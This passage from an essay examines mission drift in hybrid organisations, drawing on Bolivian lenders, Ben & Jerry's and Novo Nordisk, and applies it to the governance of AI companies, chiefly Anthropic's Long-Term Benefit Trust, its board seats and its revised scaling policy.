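Mission drift usually starts with money. A lender might, for example, use charitable grants to make small loans to market traders. Each loan costs $30 to process, whatever its size, and the lender charges 30% interest for the year. Ignoring defaults, a $100 loan breaks even, while a $1,000 loan earns $270. When the grants run out, the lender turns to commercial investors, and a few years later nearly all its funding comes from people who expect a return.

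Those investors want figures on profit, growth and late repayments, so the managers report these every month, but nobody reports how many families have been lifted out of poverty, because that is hard to measure and changes slowly. Loan officers notice which results earn praise and start to favour larger borrowers. Meanwhile the directors struggle to follow the negotiations with investors, so they recruit a banker, and later someone who has taken a company public. Both may care about poor people as much as anyone does, but the board picked them for other reasons. Eventually a new strategy redefines the mission as serving "growing businesses", and most directors think this fairly describes what the lender already does.

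A board can lose its mission through a series of reasonable appointments, without any director abandoning a belief. If one original director leaves a nine-member board each year and the board fills every vacancy with a commercial expert, the original directors lose their majority in the fifth year.

An AI company could lose its mission in the same way. It might come to depend on business customers, judge its models by sales and test scores, add directors who understand stock markets, and eventually narrow its definition of "substantial help" with a biological weapon. Screening the founding directors for their beliefs would do little to prevent this unless the company also screened their successors, and by then the people doing the screening might have different goals.

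*The governance of social enterprises* (Ebrahim, Battilana and Mair, 2014) identifies two accountability problems that make hybrids prone to drift. A hybrid has to answer for both its social and its financial performance, and to several groups with different interests. These problems reinforce each other, because the group that can withdraw its money is usually also the one that cares about the results that are easiest to measure. The people the mission is meant to help seldom have a vote, and even a public benefit corporation, as described earlier, gives them no right to sue.

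Ebrahim and colleagues also distinguish two types of hybrid. A differentiated hybrid keeps its commercial and social activities apart, like a charity that runs a shop to pay for a shelter. If the charity drifts, more of its money and attention goes to the shop, and outsiders can see this in the accounts. An integrated hybrid pursues both aims through one activity, like a lender whose loans are meant to help borrowers and earn a profit. Its drift is harder to detect, because the lender keeps making loans and only the borrowers and terms change. A company that promises to test the same models it sells is much closer to the integrated type. It will still publish safety tests after it has drifted, so outsiders have to look at what the tests measure and what happens when a model fails one.

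Cornforth (2014), in *Understanding and combating mission drift in social enterprises*, similarly divides the remedies into two kinds. An organisation can separate its commercial and social work, or it can try to integrate them, partly by selecting people carefully and training them in a shared outlook. The second remedy is a form of screening, and the best-known evidence for it comes from Bolivia.

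### Two ways of hiring in Bolivia

In the 1990s, two Bolivian nonprofits that lent to the poor set up commercial lenders, Banco Solidario (known as BancoSol) and Caja Los Andes. Few people had experience in both banking and social work, so each lender had to decide whom to hire. In *Building sustainable hybrid organizations*, Battilana and Dorado (2010) used interviews and documents to compare what the two lenders did.

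BancoSol hired experienced people from banking and social work and expected them to learn from one another, but they split into camps. The bankers thought the social workers were careless with money, and the social workers thought the bankers had no interest in the clients. The quarrel became personal, many people left, and the lending business suffered. Los Andes mostly hired young people with little work experience and trained them in its own way of making loans, which stressed doing the job well more than any grand purpose. It had far less internal conflict and grew steadily.

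Battilana and Dorado conclude that a new kind of hybrid organisation needs a common identity that balances its two outlooks, and that hiring and training are the most important early ways to create one. If this carried over to boards, it would count against the compromise of appointing a few directors who fear AI and a few who want to sell it, since they might become hostile camps. It would favour people without strong prior commitments who could learn to take both aims seriously.

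That inference calls for caution because the study compares only two lenders, and any other difference between them, such as their managers or early growth, could explain part of the result. The study is also mainly about staff. A young loan officer works under daily supervision and can absorb a company's habits within a year, whereas a director is usually senior, attends a handful of meetings and already has opinions.

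More importantly, it matters who does the training. At Los Andes the managers trained the loan officers, which is fine because loan officers work for managers. Directors oversee the chief executive, and if they learned about AI risk from him, they would probably come to see it as he does. The board would then be captured, meaning that in practice it would serve the executives. Conflict is also less of a failure on a board than in a branch office. If Los Andes had slowly moved towards richer borrowers, its harmonious staff might have been the last people to object. The study is therefore decent evidence that mixing convictions can paralyse an organisation, but weak evidence about which directors would notice that it was drifting.

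### Ben & Jerry's and its owner

Ben & Jerry's, a Vermont ice cream company with a long record of political activism, tried to protect its mission by contract. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought it in 2000, the merger agreement, filed as *Exhibit (2)(b)*, gave Ben & Jerry's a board of 11. The chief executive had one seat, Unilever filled one, and a company called Meadowbrook Lane filled two. The other seven belonged to independent directors, who would choose their own successors.

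| Matter | Who decides under the 2000 agreement |
|---|---|
| Candidates for the seven independent seats | A majority of the independent directors |
| Removing an independent director | The owner, but only at the written request of a majority of the independent directors |
| Social mission and integrity of the brand | The board has "primary responsibility" |
| New products, product standards, marketing and use of the trademark | The chief executive, but the board can block anything it reasonably finds inconsistent with the brand |
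| Hiring, paying and dismissing the chief executive | The owner, after consulting a committee of directors |
| The annual business plan, if nobody can agree on one | The owner |

The negotiators had clearly thought about mission drift. The company was supposed to develop measures of its social performance and try to make them grow faster than sales, so that success would not come to mean sales alone. Self-selection was supposed to stop the owner from filling the board with its own people. Unilever's chief counsel at the time of the deal, Ronald Soiefer, said of how long the board would last, "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock," according to Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), which gives the directors' side of the later lawsuit.

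For two decades the arrangement seems to have worked fairly well. By the directors' account, they prevented the closure of a plant in Vermont, resisted cheaper ingredients and kept out genetically modified ones. Then in May 2021 the board decided that selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank was inconsistent with the brand. Unilever at first acknowledged the board's right to make such decisions, according to Ben & Jerry's *Complaint in Ben Jerrys Homemade Inc. v. Conopco Inc* (2022), but a year later it sold the rights to the brand there without the board's consent. The directors sued, and the two sides settled in December 2022.

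Despite the settlement, the directors sued again in November 2024, alleging that Unilever had blocked statements calling for a ceasefire in Gaza and, later, that it had barred a post on the day of Donald Trump's second inauguration because it named him. They also accused Unilever of pushing out the chief executive, Dave Stever, for cooperating with them. Their brief alleges that a Unilever executive, Peter ter Kulve, told Stever in February 2024, "You need to fix your board." Unilever denied censoring anyone and said that Stever resigned voluntarily.

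If the allegation about Stever is true, Unilever had found a way around a board it couldn't dismiss. The directors could veto the chief executive's plans, but his job depended on Unilever, and someone who fears for his job has good reason to tell the board less and ask it for less.

### New rules about who may sit

In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream business, including Ben & Jerry's, as The Magnum Ice Cream Company. About a week later Ben & Jerry's announced a nine-year limit on board service. BNN Bloomberg's *Ben & Jerry's ousts board chair Mittal as it sets new term limits* (2025) reports that the chair, Anuradha Mittal, had joined in 2007, so she had to leave at once. FoodNavigator's *Ben and Jerry's removes three board members following introduction of new rules* (2025) reports that two more directors had to leave by the end of the year.

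The directors say most of the independent members had served less than nine years, so the limit alone would not have emptied the board. But the new rules also required each director to sign Magnum's code of conduct, which they allege would have given Magnum control over their personal phones. They nominated Chris Miller, a former head of the company's social mission, for an independent seat. By their account, ter Kulve welcomed him as a director, but days later Magnum rejected him under bylaws it had amended in the meantime. They also allege that Magnum changed the quorum so that the board could meet without any independent directors. Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) reported that six of the eight directors had gone by late January, and that the remaining two had links to Magnum and Unilever.

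So an owner that had promised not to remove the directors changed the rules on who could serve. The directors argue that this amounts to removing them. Magnum says the rules are consistent with the merger agreement and with ordinary corporate governance, and part of that argument is reasonable. Many companies limit directors' terms, and the 2000 agreement did require every board member to follow Unilever's code of business conduct. The term limit is harder to defend because the agreement sets one-year terms but no maximum number of them, and no owner had claimed in 25 years that there was one.

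On 21 August 2026 Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the directors' ten claims and part of an eighth, including most of those about political censorship. He found that the board's powers "do not include the right to sue on behalf of Ben & Jerry's" (Inklebarger, 2026, *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever*), but acknowledged that this limit was in tension with the authority the agreement gives the board. He let the directors continue to challenge the new eligibility rules and to sue on their own behalf over payments that Unilever had allegedly missed (Claims Journal, 2026, *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism*). The court has not yet decided whether those rules, which emptied the board, were lawful.

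The weakness goes back to the original contract, which gave no individual the right to enforce the clauses on the social mission and the brand. Only the parties to the contract could enforce them, and those were Unilever's subsidiaries and Ben & Jerry's itself, the company Unilever was buying. Individuals could enforce some other promises. For example, directors could sue over appointments and removals, and two named people could jointly sue over jobs and wages. Food Online (2000) reported at the time that two board members could sue Unilever at Unilever's expense.

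Five days after the ruling, Ben & Jerry's announced three new independent directors and a plan to replace the charitable foundation it had funded for decades. Wells-Spackman (2026), in *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*, reports that co-founder Ben Cohen thinks the company added the directors improperly, while a spokeswoman said the appointments gave the company the governance the merger agreement requires. The old foundation had already said it would close at the end of 2026. Alfred (2026), in *Ben & Jerry's Foundation says it will shut down amid legal dispute*, reports that Ben & Jerry's corporate parent had cut off the foundation's money and evicted its three staff.

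*Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission* (Mirza, 2026) reports that the new directors have backgrounds in environmental and social justice, civil rights, economic equity and free speech. Their biographies alone do not show whether the board's mission is safe. The old directors chose their own successors, whereas the company chose these three after its owner had forced out their predecessors. They may well prove independent-minded, but they know what happened to the last board that defied the owner, and research on co-opted directors suggests that it matters who was in charge when a director joined.

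In its counterclaims of 4 September, Magnum alleges that Mittal appointed friends to the old board over independent candidates and channelled about $350,000 from the foundation to a nonprofit she had founded, as reported in Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026). Mittal's lawyer called the allegations part of a campaign of character assassination over her support for Palestinian rights. The two sides also disagree about an earlier audit of the foundation, which Alfred says found conflicts of interest and the directors say found no wrongdoing.

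Whether or not these allegations are true, directors who pick their own successors answer to almost no one, and they too can drift from the mission. The company's charter under the 2000 agreement called its mission "progressive, nonpartisan". A critic could argue that the board moved away from that mission when it wanted to attack a president by name, although the directors reply that the company had criticised presidents' policies for decades. A board chosen for its convictions may apply them more strictly over time, or to matters its founders never had in mind.

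The Ben & Jerry's directors lost their seats without becoming more commercially minded. To judge an AI company's promise, outsiders therefore need to know more than who elects the directors, whether that is the shareholders or a trust like Anthropic's, whose own members have changed over the years. They also need to know who can rewrite the eligibility rules, the quorum and the size of the board, who pays for its work, and who can go to court if the owner ignores it. Overriding the Ben & Jerry's board did have consequences. The other co-founder, Jerry Greenfield, resigned in protest in September 2025, and Cohen started a public campaign against Magnum. Magnum went ahead anyway, and says the brand is thriving.

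### When the foundation wants more profit

A company could try to keep its board from losing the mission by giving voting control to an owner committed to it. Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of the weight-loss drug Wegovy, has such an owner. The Novo Nordisk Foundation holds a little over a quarter of the company's shares but about three-quarters of the votes, and spends its income largely on research and humanitarian causes. No outside investor can remove directors whom the foundation supports.

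In 2025 the foundation used its power to get a more commercial board. Novo Nordisk was losing ground to its rival Eli Lilly in the United States, and its share price had fallen by more than half in a year. It replaced its chief executive that summer. In October it announced that its chair, Helge Lund, and the six other independent directors would leave because they and the foundation could not agree on the board's future. The directors wanted to add some new skills while keeping some continuity, but the foundation wanted a more thorough change. Lars Rebien Sørensen, who chaired the foundation and had once run the company, complained that the board had been too slow to recognise changes in the American market. In November shareholders also elected him chair of the company.

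This was not clearly drift, because the foundation's statutes make it responsible for giving the Novo companies a stable basis for their business as well as for supporting good causes. A foundation worried about falling sales was doing part of its job. Its grants also depend on the company's success. In Ebrahim and colleagues' terms, it is a differentiated hybrid, which uses profit from one activity to pay for another. Such an owner can sincerely believe that more sales will mean more good works.

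But the case shows that a mission-holder's control over directors can be used for either purpose. The foundation replaced most of the board's elected members within a month of announcing the disagreement, without needing the new eligibility rules that Magnum used. If the people who run a foundation come to measure its success by the value of its shares, nobody else has the votes to stop them. The OpenAI Foundation also holds a large stake in the company it controls, and could face the same temptation when a safety delay would lower the stake's value.

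### Drift or learning?

Calling a change "drift" assumes that the old mission was right, and it may not have been. The founders of the invented lender might have believed that tiny loans lift families out of poverty, then learned from ten years of records that they mostly don't, while larger loans to small workshops create steady jobs. Moving to larger loans would then help the poor more and also earn more. The case for changing one's mind is even stronger in AI, because companies write their safety commitments before they know what their models will be able to do. A test that looked sensible two years ago might turn out to block harmless systems and miss dangerous ones. A board that refused to reconsider such a test would resemble the central banker who ignores recessions.

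A board that has drifted from its mission will also call the change learning, and its members may believe it. Their sincerity therefore doesn't help distinguish drift from learning, though several kinds of evidence do.

One sign that a board has learned something, rather than drifted from its mission, is that the company explained in advance what would change its mind. If it said two years ago that it would relax a rule if a certain study found no danger, and the study then found none, the change looks like learning. An explanation that first appears in the week of a launch is much weaker evidence. Magnum does badly on this test. By the directors' account, it had told investors that the spin-off would not change how Ben & Jerry's was governed, and days after the spin-off it introduced a retroactive term limit that removed directors who were suing Unilever, its former parent.

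Another test is whether the changes always favour revenue. A board that is learning honestly should sometimes make changes that cost money, because some dangers turn out to be worse than expected. The number of changes matters, though. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an honest board relaxes a rule in 70% of its changes, because its first rules were deliberately cautious, and tightens it in the other 30%, while a board that has drifted relaxes it in 95%. An outsider who first thinks the two kinds of board are equally likely, then sees three changes that all relax the rules, should put the chance of drift at about 71%. After eight such changes, it is about 92%. Two or three convenient revisions are therefore weak grounds for an accusation, but a long series is quite strong evidence, even against a board that had good reason to start out strict.

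Who agreed to the change also matters. A change is much more reassuring if the directors who cared most about the old rule examined the new evidence and accepted it than if they left first and their successors made the change. Such departures are common, because directors whose politics differ from a new chief executive's are more likely to leave. Outsiders can check which happened only if the company publishes its reasons for the change and lets departing directors speak freely.

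None of these tests is enough on its own. Novo Nordisk's foundation gave its reasons openly, and its statutes allowed for them, but the change was meant to increase sales. An AI company could pass the first test and fail the second by announcing years ahead that it would relax its promise whenever a rival did. Outsiders would have fair warning but little reason to rely on the promise.

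## Anthropic's trust and the choice of directors by outsiders

Anthropic's founders wanted a board that would keep to the company's mission even when shareholders preferred profit, so they let people who own none of its stock choose most of the directors. Their first investment documents, in 2021, provided for a Long-Term Benefit Committee. In 2023 they replaced it with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has up to five trustees and now elects four of the seven directors.

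Anthropic said at the time that it didn't think being a public benefit corporation was enough, because only shareholders can elect, remove or sue such a company's directors. Customers and suppliers can demand better terms if the company's conduct harms them, but people who might die in an AI disaster have no contract to renegotiate. The trust was to act for them as "a different kind of stockholder". The founders expected it to leave everyday business alone and focus on extreme events. For example, it could make sure executives had good reason to test a new model for catastrophic risks instead of rushing to be first to market.

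### From trustees to directors to executives

Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 with five classes of stock, which Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the draft prospectus, sets out.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other ordinary shareholders | 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
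| F (one share) | A company that the seven co-founders own | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing a majority of the directors | No |

The trust uses its share to elect four directors, whom the company calls Class T directors. The general vote fills the other three seats, and the founders' share outvotes everyone else there, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Outside investors can decide those three seats only when most of the founders can't agree how to vote. The founders' share then follows the split among Class A shares (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

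Investors who held preferred stock used to elect one director. They chose Yasmin Razavi, a partner at the venture capital firm Spark Capital, who was still on the board in late October. Under the new charter, whoever holds that board seat depends on the founders' votes.

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that, according to Anthropic's S-1, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. If they think a model is too dangerous to release, they can't order the chief executive, Dario Amodei, to hold it back. They can advise him or the directors, or replace directors who won't act. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a Swiss version of a Wall Street Journal article, says the trust can stop company decisions, but it can do so only in these indirect ways.

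The trust has a right to advance notice of some major actions. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the charter that applied before the listing, gives the examples of transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the shares. Notice gives the trustees time to talk to their directors before a deal closes. But a bad safety test result is a different kind of event, and the trustees would probably have to hear about it from the executives or the board.

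It is also unclear who decides on a dangerous release. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, says in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that he hadn't seen an explicit mandate in the prospectus to defer to the board. Delaware law lets the board take over any such decision, but the directors have to know about it first.

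### Who chooses the trustees

Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees after a year of searching and interviewing. Since then the trustees have chosen their successors. Zinner reports that they do so by majority vote, after notifying the board's nominating committee, and that they serve one-year terms with no limit on renewal. When Anthropic announced an earlier appointment, it described the trustees as choosing new colleagues in consultation with the company.

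When Anthropic's trust has four trustees, three of them can admit a fifth. Three can presumably also remove a colleague by not renewing their one-year term. Like Ben & Jerry's former independent directors, the trustees answer to almost no one, and they control a far more powerful company.

Frazier called the choice of five people for such a role "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He thought the founders' part in choosing the first trustees could help preserve the mission or could raise doubts about the trustees' independence. Those doubts should weaken as the first group leaves. However, the company still hears about each candidate in advance, and trustees who want to work well with its executives are unlikely to choose someone the executives strongly dislike.

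### The seat that employees can decide

The trust can freely appoint and remove only three of its four directors. The fourth is a "designated" director. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the trust's choice for that seat and send the decision to a vote of Anthropic's employees. It can do the same if the trust tries to remove the designated director without alleging misconduct.

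Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, sits on the nominating committee. Nasdaq normally expects listed companies to fill that committee with independent directors, but it exempts a "controlled company", in which one holder can elect most of the board. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, explains that Anthropic qualifies because of the trust. So an executive is legally allowed to help review the trust's choice of director because the trust controls the board.

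This seat, one of seven, gives the trust its majority. If the founders' three directors oppose holding back a model, the proposal passes only if all four Class T directors support it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the four would support it with probability 0.8, independently of the others. It then passes with probability 0.8⁴, or about 41%. If management has used the employee vote to get a designated director who would support it only half the time, the probability drops to about 26%. Real directors see the same evidence and talk to one another, so their votes would be correlated and the true probabilities would be higher, but one Class T director who was absent, undecided or easily persuaded could still defeat the proposal.

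The employee vote gives a formal role to a group that proved decisive at OpenAI in 2023. Anthropic's employees could get their way over the designated seat without threatening to leave. This might protect the mission, because many of them joined Anthropic out of concern about AI, and they could defeat trustees who had stopped caring about it. But they also own stock or hope to, they work for the executives, and in a dispute they would hear the executives' version first. Employees are most likely to back the trust when the trustees have explained themselves in detail beforehand, which OpenAI's directors failed to do.

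### What an empty seat does

Jay Kreps, co-founder of the software company Confluent, was one of the trust's directors until he resigned in May 2026, probably because of a conflict of interest, according to loops. The trust had not replaced him by late October. Six directors remained, and by loops's count the trust had elected three of them: Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan. The other three were the Amodeis and Razavi.

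Under the charter of that time, the chief executive broke ties, provided he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the vote. If the trust's three directors wanted to delay a launch by two months and the other three wanted to go ahead, the vote would be tied. A tied motion normally fails, so the result would depend on which side needed to pass a motion.

| Board | If a launch needs the board's approval | If a launch goes ahead unless the board stops it |
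|---|---|---|
| Seven directors, four for delay | Delay | Delay |
| Six directors, split evenly, no tie-break | Delay | Launch |
| Six directors, split evenly, chief executive breaks the tie for launch | Launch | Launch |

With the tie-break, one vacant seat was enough to turn the trust's majority into a minority, whichever side needed the motion to pass. Dario Amodei could hardly have broken a tie on a motion to dismiss him, since he would have had an obvious conflict of interest, but a tied motion would have failed anyway.

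Anthropic replaced that charter when it went public, so the tie-break may no longer apply. Even without the tie-break, an empty trust seat leaves the board in the middle row, where the executives win unless they need the board's permission. If Frazier is right that the prospectus has no explicit rule about dangerous releases, they may well not need that permission.

The trustees could have avoided the problem by appointing someone. They may have had good reasons to wait, since few people are suitable and a company about to go public needs to vet a new director carefully. But for at least five months they gave up the majority that the founders had spent years phasing in, and that they had gained the right to only in February. Slow trustees can weaken a board like this one, as owners and executives can.

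### From effective altruists to a central banker

The affiliations of the first five trustees were easy to identify. Paul Christiano had founded the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to keep advanced AI under human control. Zach Robinson was interim head of the American arm of Effective Ventures, the charity at the centre of effective altruism. Kanika Bahl ran Evidence Action, which delivers cheap health programmes of the kind the movement's donors favour. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, had been a managing director of GiveWell, the movement's best-known charity evaluator. Jason Matheny ran the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the US government.

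By October 2026 only Shah was left. His fellow trustees were Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who helped discover that the expansion of the universe is accelerating. Christiano went to work for the US government in 2024 and has since joined the board of OpenAI's foundation.

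None of the trust's directors has made a career in AI safety. Hastings co-founded Netflix, and Narasimhan runs the drug company Novartis. Liddell was finance chief at Microsoft and General Motors, and later worked in Donald Trump's White House.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". He seems right about the trustees. In the S-1, Anthropic still describes trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, almost exactly as it did in 2023. The four current trustees cover the last three subjects well, but the trust would have to rely on what they have learned about AI safety on the job.

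### Drift, legitimacy or judgement

Mission drift is one explanation that fits the choice of directors quite well. Liddell was General Motors' finance chief when it returned to the stock market in 2010, and a company preparing the largest listing in history would want someone with that experience.

The timing fits less well. Kreps joined the board in 2024, when the remaining trustees all came from the original group. The trustees with the closest links to effective altruism were therefore already choosing a software entrepreneur, so a change in trustees can't fully explain the choice of business directors. The head of a national security think tank, the central banker and the physicist who have since joined the trust also have no more obvious interest in Anthropic's sales than the people they replaced. A particular set of beliefs about AI has faded on the trust, but so far no commercial outlook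 has replaced it.

A search for legitimacy better explains the choice of trustees. In Letterie and Swank's model of advisers, a leader who must win over a sceptical parliament might choose an adviser whom parliament trusts. Bernanke is much better known to investors and senators than the Alignment Research Center is. Anthropic (2026) announced his appointment on 9 July, weeks after confidentially filing to go public, and Stubbs followed in October, days before the public filing.

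Choosing trustees for their reputation can make a trust harder to override. If the founders tried to get round a trust that included Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, newspapers would report it and he could easily make himself heard. By Lohmann's account of central banks, such arrangements hold because an audience is paying attention. After 2023, people who disliked what OpenAI's directors had done could dismiss them as inexperienced idealists. They could not plausibly say that about Bernanke, who is also the only trustee to have run the kind of institution that Rogoff's theory describes.

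The remaining possibility is that the trustees and the company screen for judgement rather than doctrine. Kahn reported that Daniela Amodei praised Stubbs for following the evidence "even when it went against the prevailing wisdom of the field". In 2023 Anthropic had said it looked for thoughtfulness, strong character and a deep understanding of AI's risks and benefits. Two of these three qualities concern judgement, so judgement was part of the search from the start. A good argument for this kind of screening is that a physicist who once had to accept a result almost nobody expected may be better at interpreting an ambiguous safety test than somebody who has been predicting catastrophe for a decade.

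Companies praise the judgement of everyone they appoint, so that praise is weak evidence of why a director was chosen. If directors were chosen for their judgement rather than to impress outsiders, they would sometimes surprise the executives instead of mostly endorsing decisions the executives had already made. The board's record is too short and too private to show which is happening. The appointments fit both explanations about equally well, and they fit drift only if drift means losing interest in AI safety as a speciality.

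The change in trustees affects what outsiders can infer from a trustee's approval of a risky release. When Christiano was a trustee, his approval would have meant a lot to people who worry about AI, because he had spent years working on its risks. Bernanke's approval would reassure many more people, but they would learn less from it about the model.

### A trustee who became an executive

Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, left the trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. He joined the management that the trust indirectly oversees.

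Under the trust's rules, trustees hold no equity, so they don't gain when the share price rises. But the rules don't cover the hope of a job, and a senior post at a company worth more than a trillion dollars is very desirable. A trustee who wants such a post has reason to be agreeable, even if nobody ever mentions one. Nothing suggests that this influenced Cuéllar's work as a trustee, but outsiders can't tell, and his move shows every later trustee that such a job is possible.

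Letting trustees join the company can also have benefits. Cuéllar presumably understands the trust's purpose better than an executive hired from elsewhere, and he may take its concerns seriously from within. A trust that barred its members from ever working in the industry would also find it harder to recruit people who know about AI. A waiting period of a year or two before a trustee could join the company would solve most of the problem with few drawbacks. Regulators and central banks commonly impose such waiting periods on their own staff.

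Cuéllar's departure also left the trust with only three of its five members for about two months, until Stubbs joined. Those three were supposed to be finding a director to replace Kreps.

### The revised scaling policy

The clearest test of whether the trust makes Anthropic's promises more credible came in February 2026, when the company rewrote its most important promise, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy, first published in September 2023, defined levels of dangerous capability, such as being able to give serious help to someone building a biological weapon. If a model reached one of these levels, Anthropic would not release it, and in some cases would not continue training it, until specified safeguards were in place.

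The February version, the policy's third, no longer makes that promise unconditionally. It separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the strictest requirements are now in the second category. In return, Anthropic committed to publishing a roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models, with outside review in some cases. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, told Time magazine that it wouldn't help anyone if Anthropic stopped training models while its competitors carried on.

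Anthropic took the same position with investors in October. As Mowshowitz reads the S-1, the company will let outside evaluators work inside it, but it won't slow frontier development alone and wants any such measures to apply across the industry. He also thinks the filing understates how much Anthropic would sacrifice for safety.

Kaplan's argument has some force, since stopping prevents less harm when a rival is about to launch something equally dangerous. But the old promise mattered because it applied even when rivals raced ahead. A company that will pause only if others do has promised much less, since it can usually point to a rival that hasn't paused.

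The change to Anthropic's safety policy could reflect either learning or drift. Anthropic gave some warning in 2024, when it wrote in the policy that it might lower its safeguards if a competitor reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection. The new version goes further, but in a direction that careful readers could have foreseen. The change also suits Anthropic commercially, though the risk reports take resources to produce and give critics material. It is unclear whether the people who cared most about the old rule agreed to drop it, and Christiano, the trustee who knew most about the technical questions, had left nearly two years before.

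Under the policy's terms, the board had to consult the trust about changes but could approve them without its consent. The trust also hadn't yet elected a majority of the sitting directors. It gained the right to elect four in February, but Narasimhan joined only in April, so its directors held at most three seats when the policy changed. If the trustees had considered the revision a betrayal, they could have declined to keep Hastings and Liddell on the board, but they kept both. They may have agreed with the revision, or they may have disliked it and decided that it wasn't worth a fight.

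The trust did not hold Anthropic to the exact wording of its best-known promise. Its designers never meant it to, because they wanted a board that could weigh risks and benefits as circumstances changed. This is close to Rogoff's case for a strict central banker over a written rule. But the less a company binds itself in writing, the more outsiders must rely on the people who decide. Since February, it has therefore mattered more that the trust keeps its seats filled and chooses directors who would say no.

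### Advice on Mythos

The trustees seem to have influenced at least one release decision. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations, because the model was unusually good at finding ways to break into software. The Financial Times reported in September that trustees had encouraged this limited release.

If that's right, the trust was doing part of its job. Trustees learned of a dangerous capability before the public did and urged executives to take the cautious option, and the executives listened. Critics who consider the trustees ornamental have to explain this.

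This is still fairly weak evidence about what would happen in a dispute. "Encouraged" could mean anything from changing Amodei's mind to agreeing with a plan he had already made. A limited release also suited Anthropic in some ways, since it could work with large customers to repair their software and avoid blame if criminals misused the model. Testing whether the trust can enforce a decision would require a case in which the executives wanted to go ahead, the trustees wanted to stop, and a delay would have been expensive, but no such case has become public.

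### Whether anyone can overrule the trust

Critics doubted the trust's power long before it had a majority. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that stockholders can apparently overrule, modify or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had neither published the details nor shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Commenters on the LessWrong version discussed a pause lasting months or years. One reasoned that Google and Amazon must have more power than the trust, because otherwise they wouldn't have invested. Another replied that investors often accept some chance of losing everything if the expected return is high enough.

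The trust's designers agree that stockholders can override the trustees, and defend this as deliberate. Morley and colleagues, the company's lawyers, described it as a failsafe. Stockholders can change the arrangement without the trustees' consent, but only by a supermajority that grows over time. This was meant to make changes easier early on, when nobody knew whether the trust would work, and harder later, when the technology is more powerful. Until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board, the directors could also make changes with the trustees' agreement. The supermajority rule closely fits the model of a blocking board, which implies that overriding should get harder over time but remain possible, so that a trust that has gone badly wrong can be removed.

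The failsafe's strength depends on numbers and wording in documents that outsiders have mostly had to guess at. In early October, loops found nothing in the charter that let other shareholders override the trust, and converting the trust's stock into ordinary shares required the trust's own consent. The failsafe therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. Anthropic also had not published a voting agreement that the trust had apparently joined and that might limit whom the trust can appoint. loops thought Anthropic should publish both, and might do so as part of the listing. Anthropic did disclose in the prospectus how trustees take and leave office, which was a real improvement. But outsiders can't fully credit the trust with powers that depend on the terms of a private contract.

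The listing also changed who might override the trust. By Zinner's figures, Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic after the offering and Google 13.4%, but their Class N shares have no vote on general matters. If the failsafe counts votes the same way, these two companies, which critics originally suspected might use it, can't. The founders are much better placed, since their special share gives them 50.1% of the general vote and each also has about 240 million Class A shares. Lichtenberg's figures imply roughly 17 billion shares in total, at least a third of them Class N, so the founders hold around 15% of Class A and about 57% of the general vote. If the supermajority were two-thirds, they would need fewer than a quarter of the remaining votes.

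That calculation uses an invented threshold, but it is consistent with Mowshowitz's conclusion that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He expects the founders to largely run the company as long as their special share lasts. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reports that the company asked its shareholders to approve that share before the listing. Investors who wanted Anthropic to move faster have thus lost most of their power over it, but the trust offers much weaker protection against the founders, who made the safety promises.

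Investors without votes can still apply pressure, as Microsoft showed at OpenAI. Google, Amazon and Anthropic's chip suppliers have contracts that determine when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. Zinner notes that there is no evidence any supplier has used these rights as leverage. But about $70.7 billion of Anthropic's roughly $900 billion in commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, falls due within twelve months of September 2026. A board that held back the company's best model for a year would have to explain how it would pay these bills. For now it could, because Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from the listing and the accompanying private share sale, more than one and a half times the first year's commitments, but later boards may have less money to spare.

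### When the founders have gone

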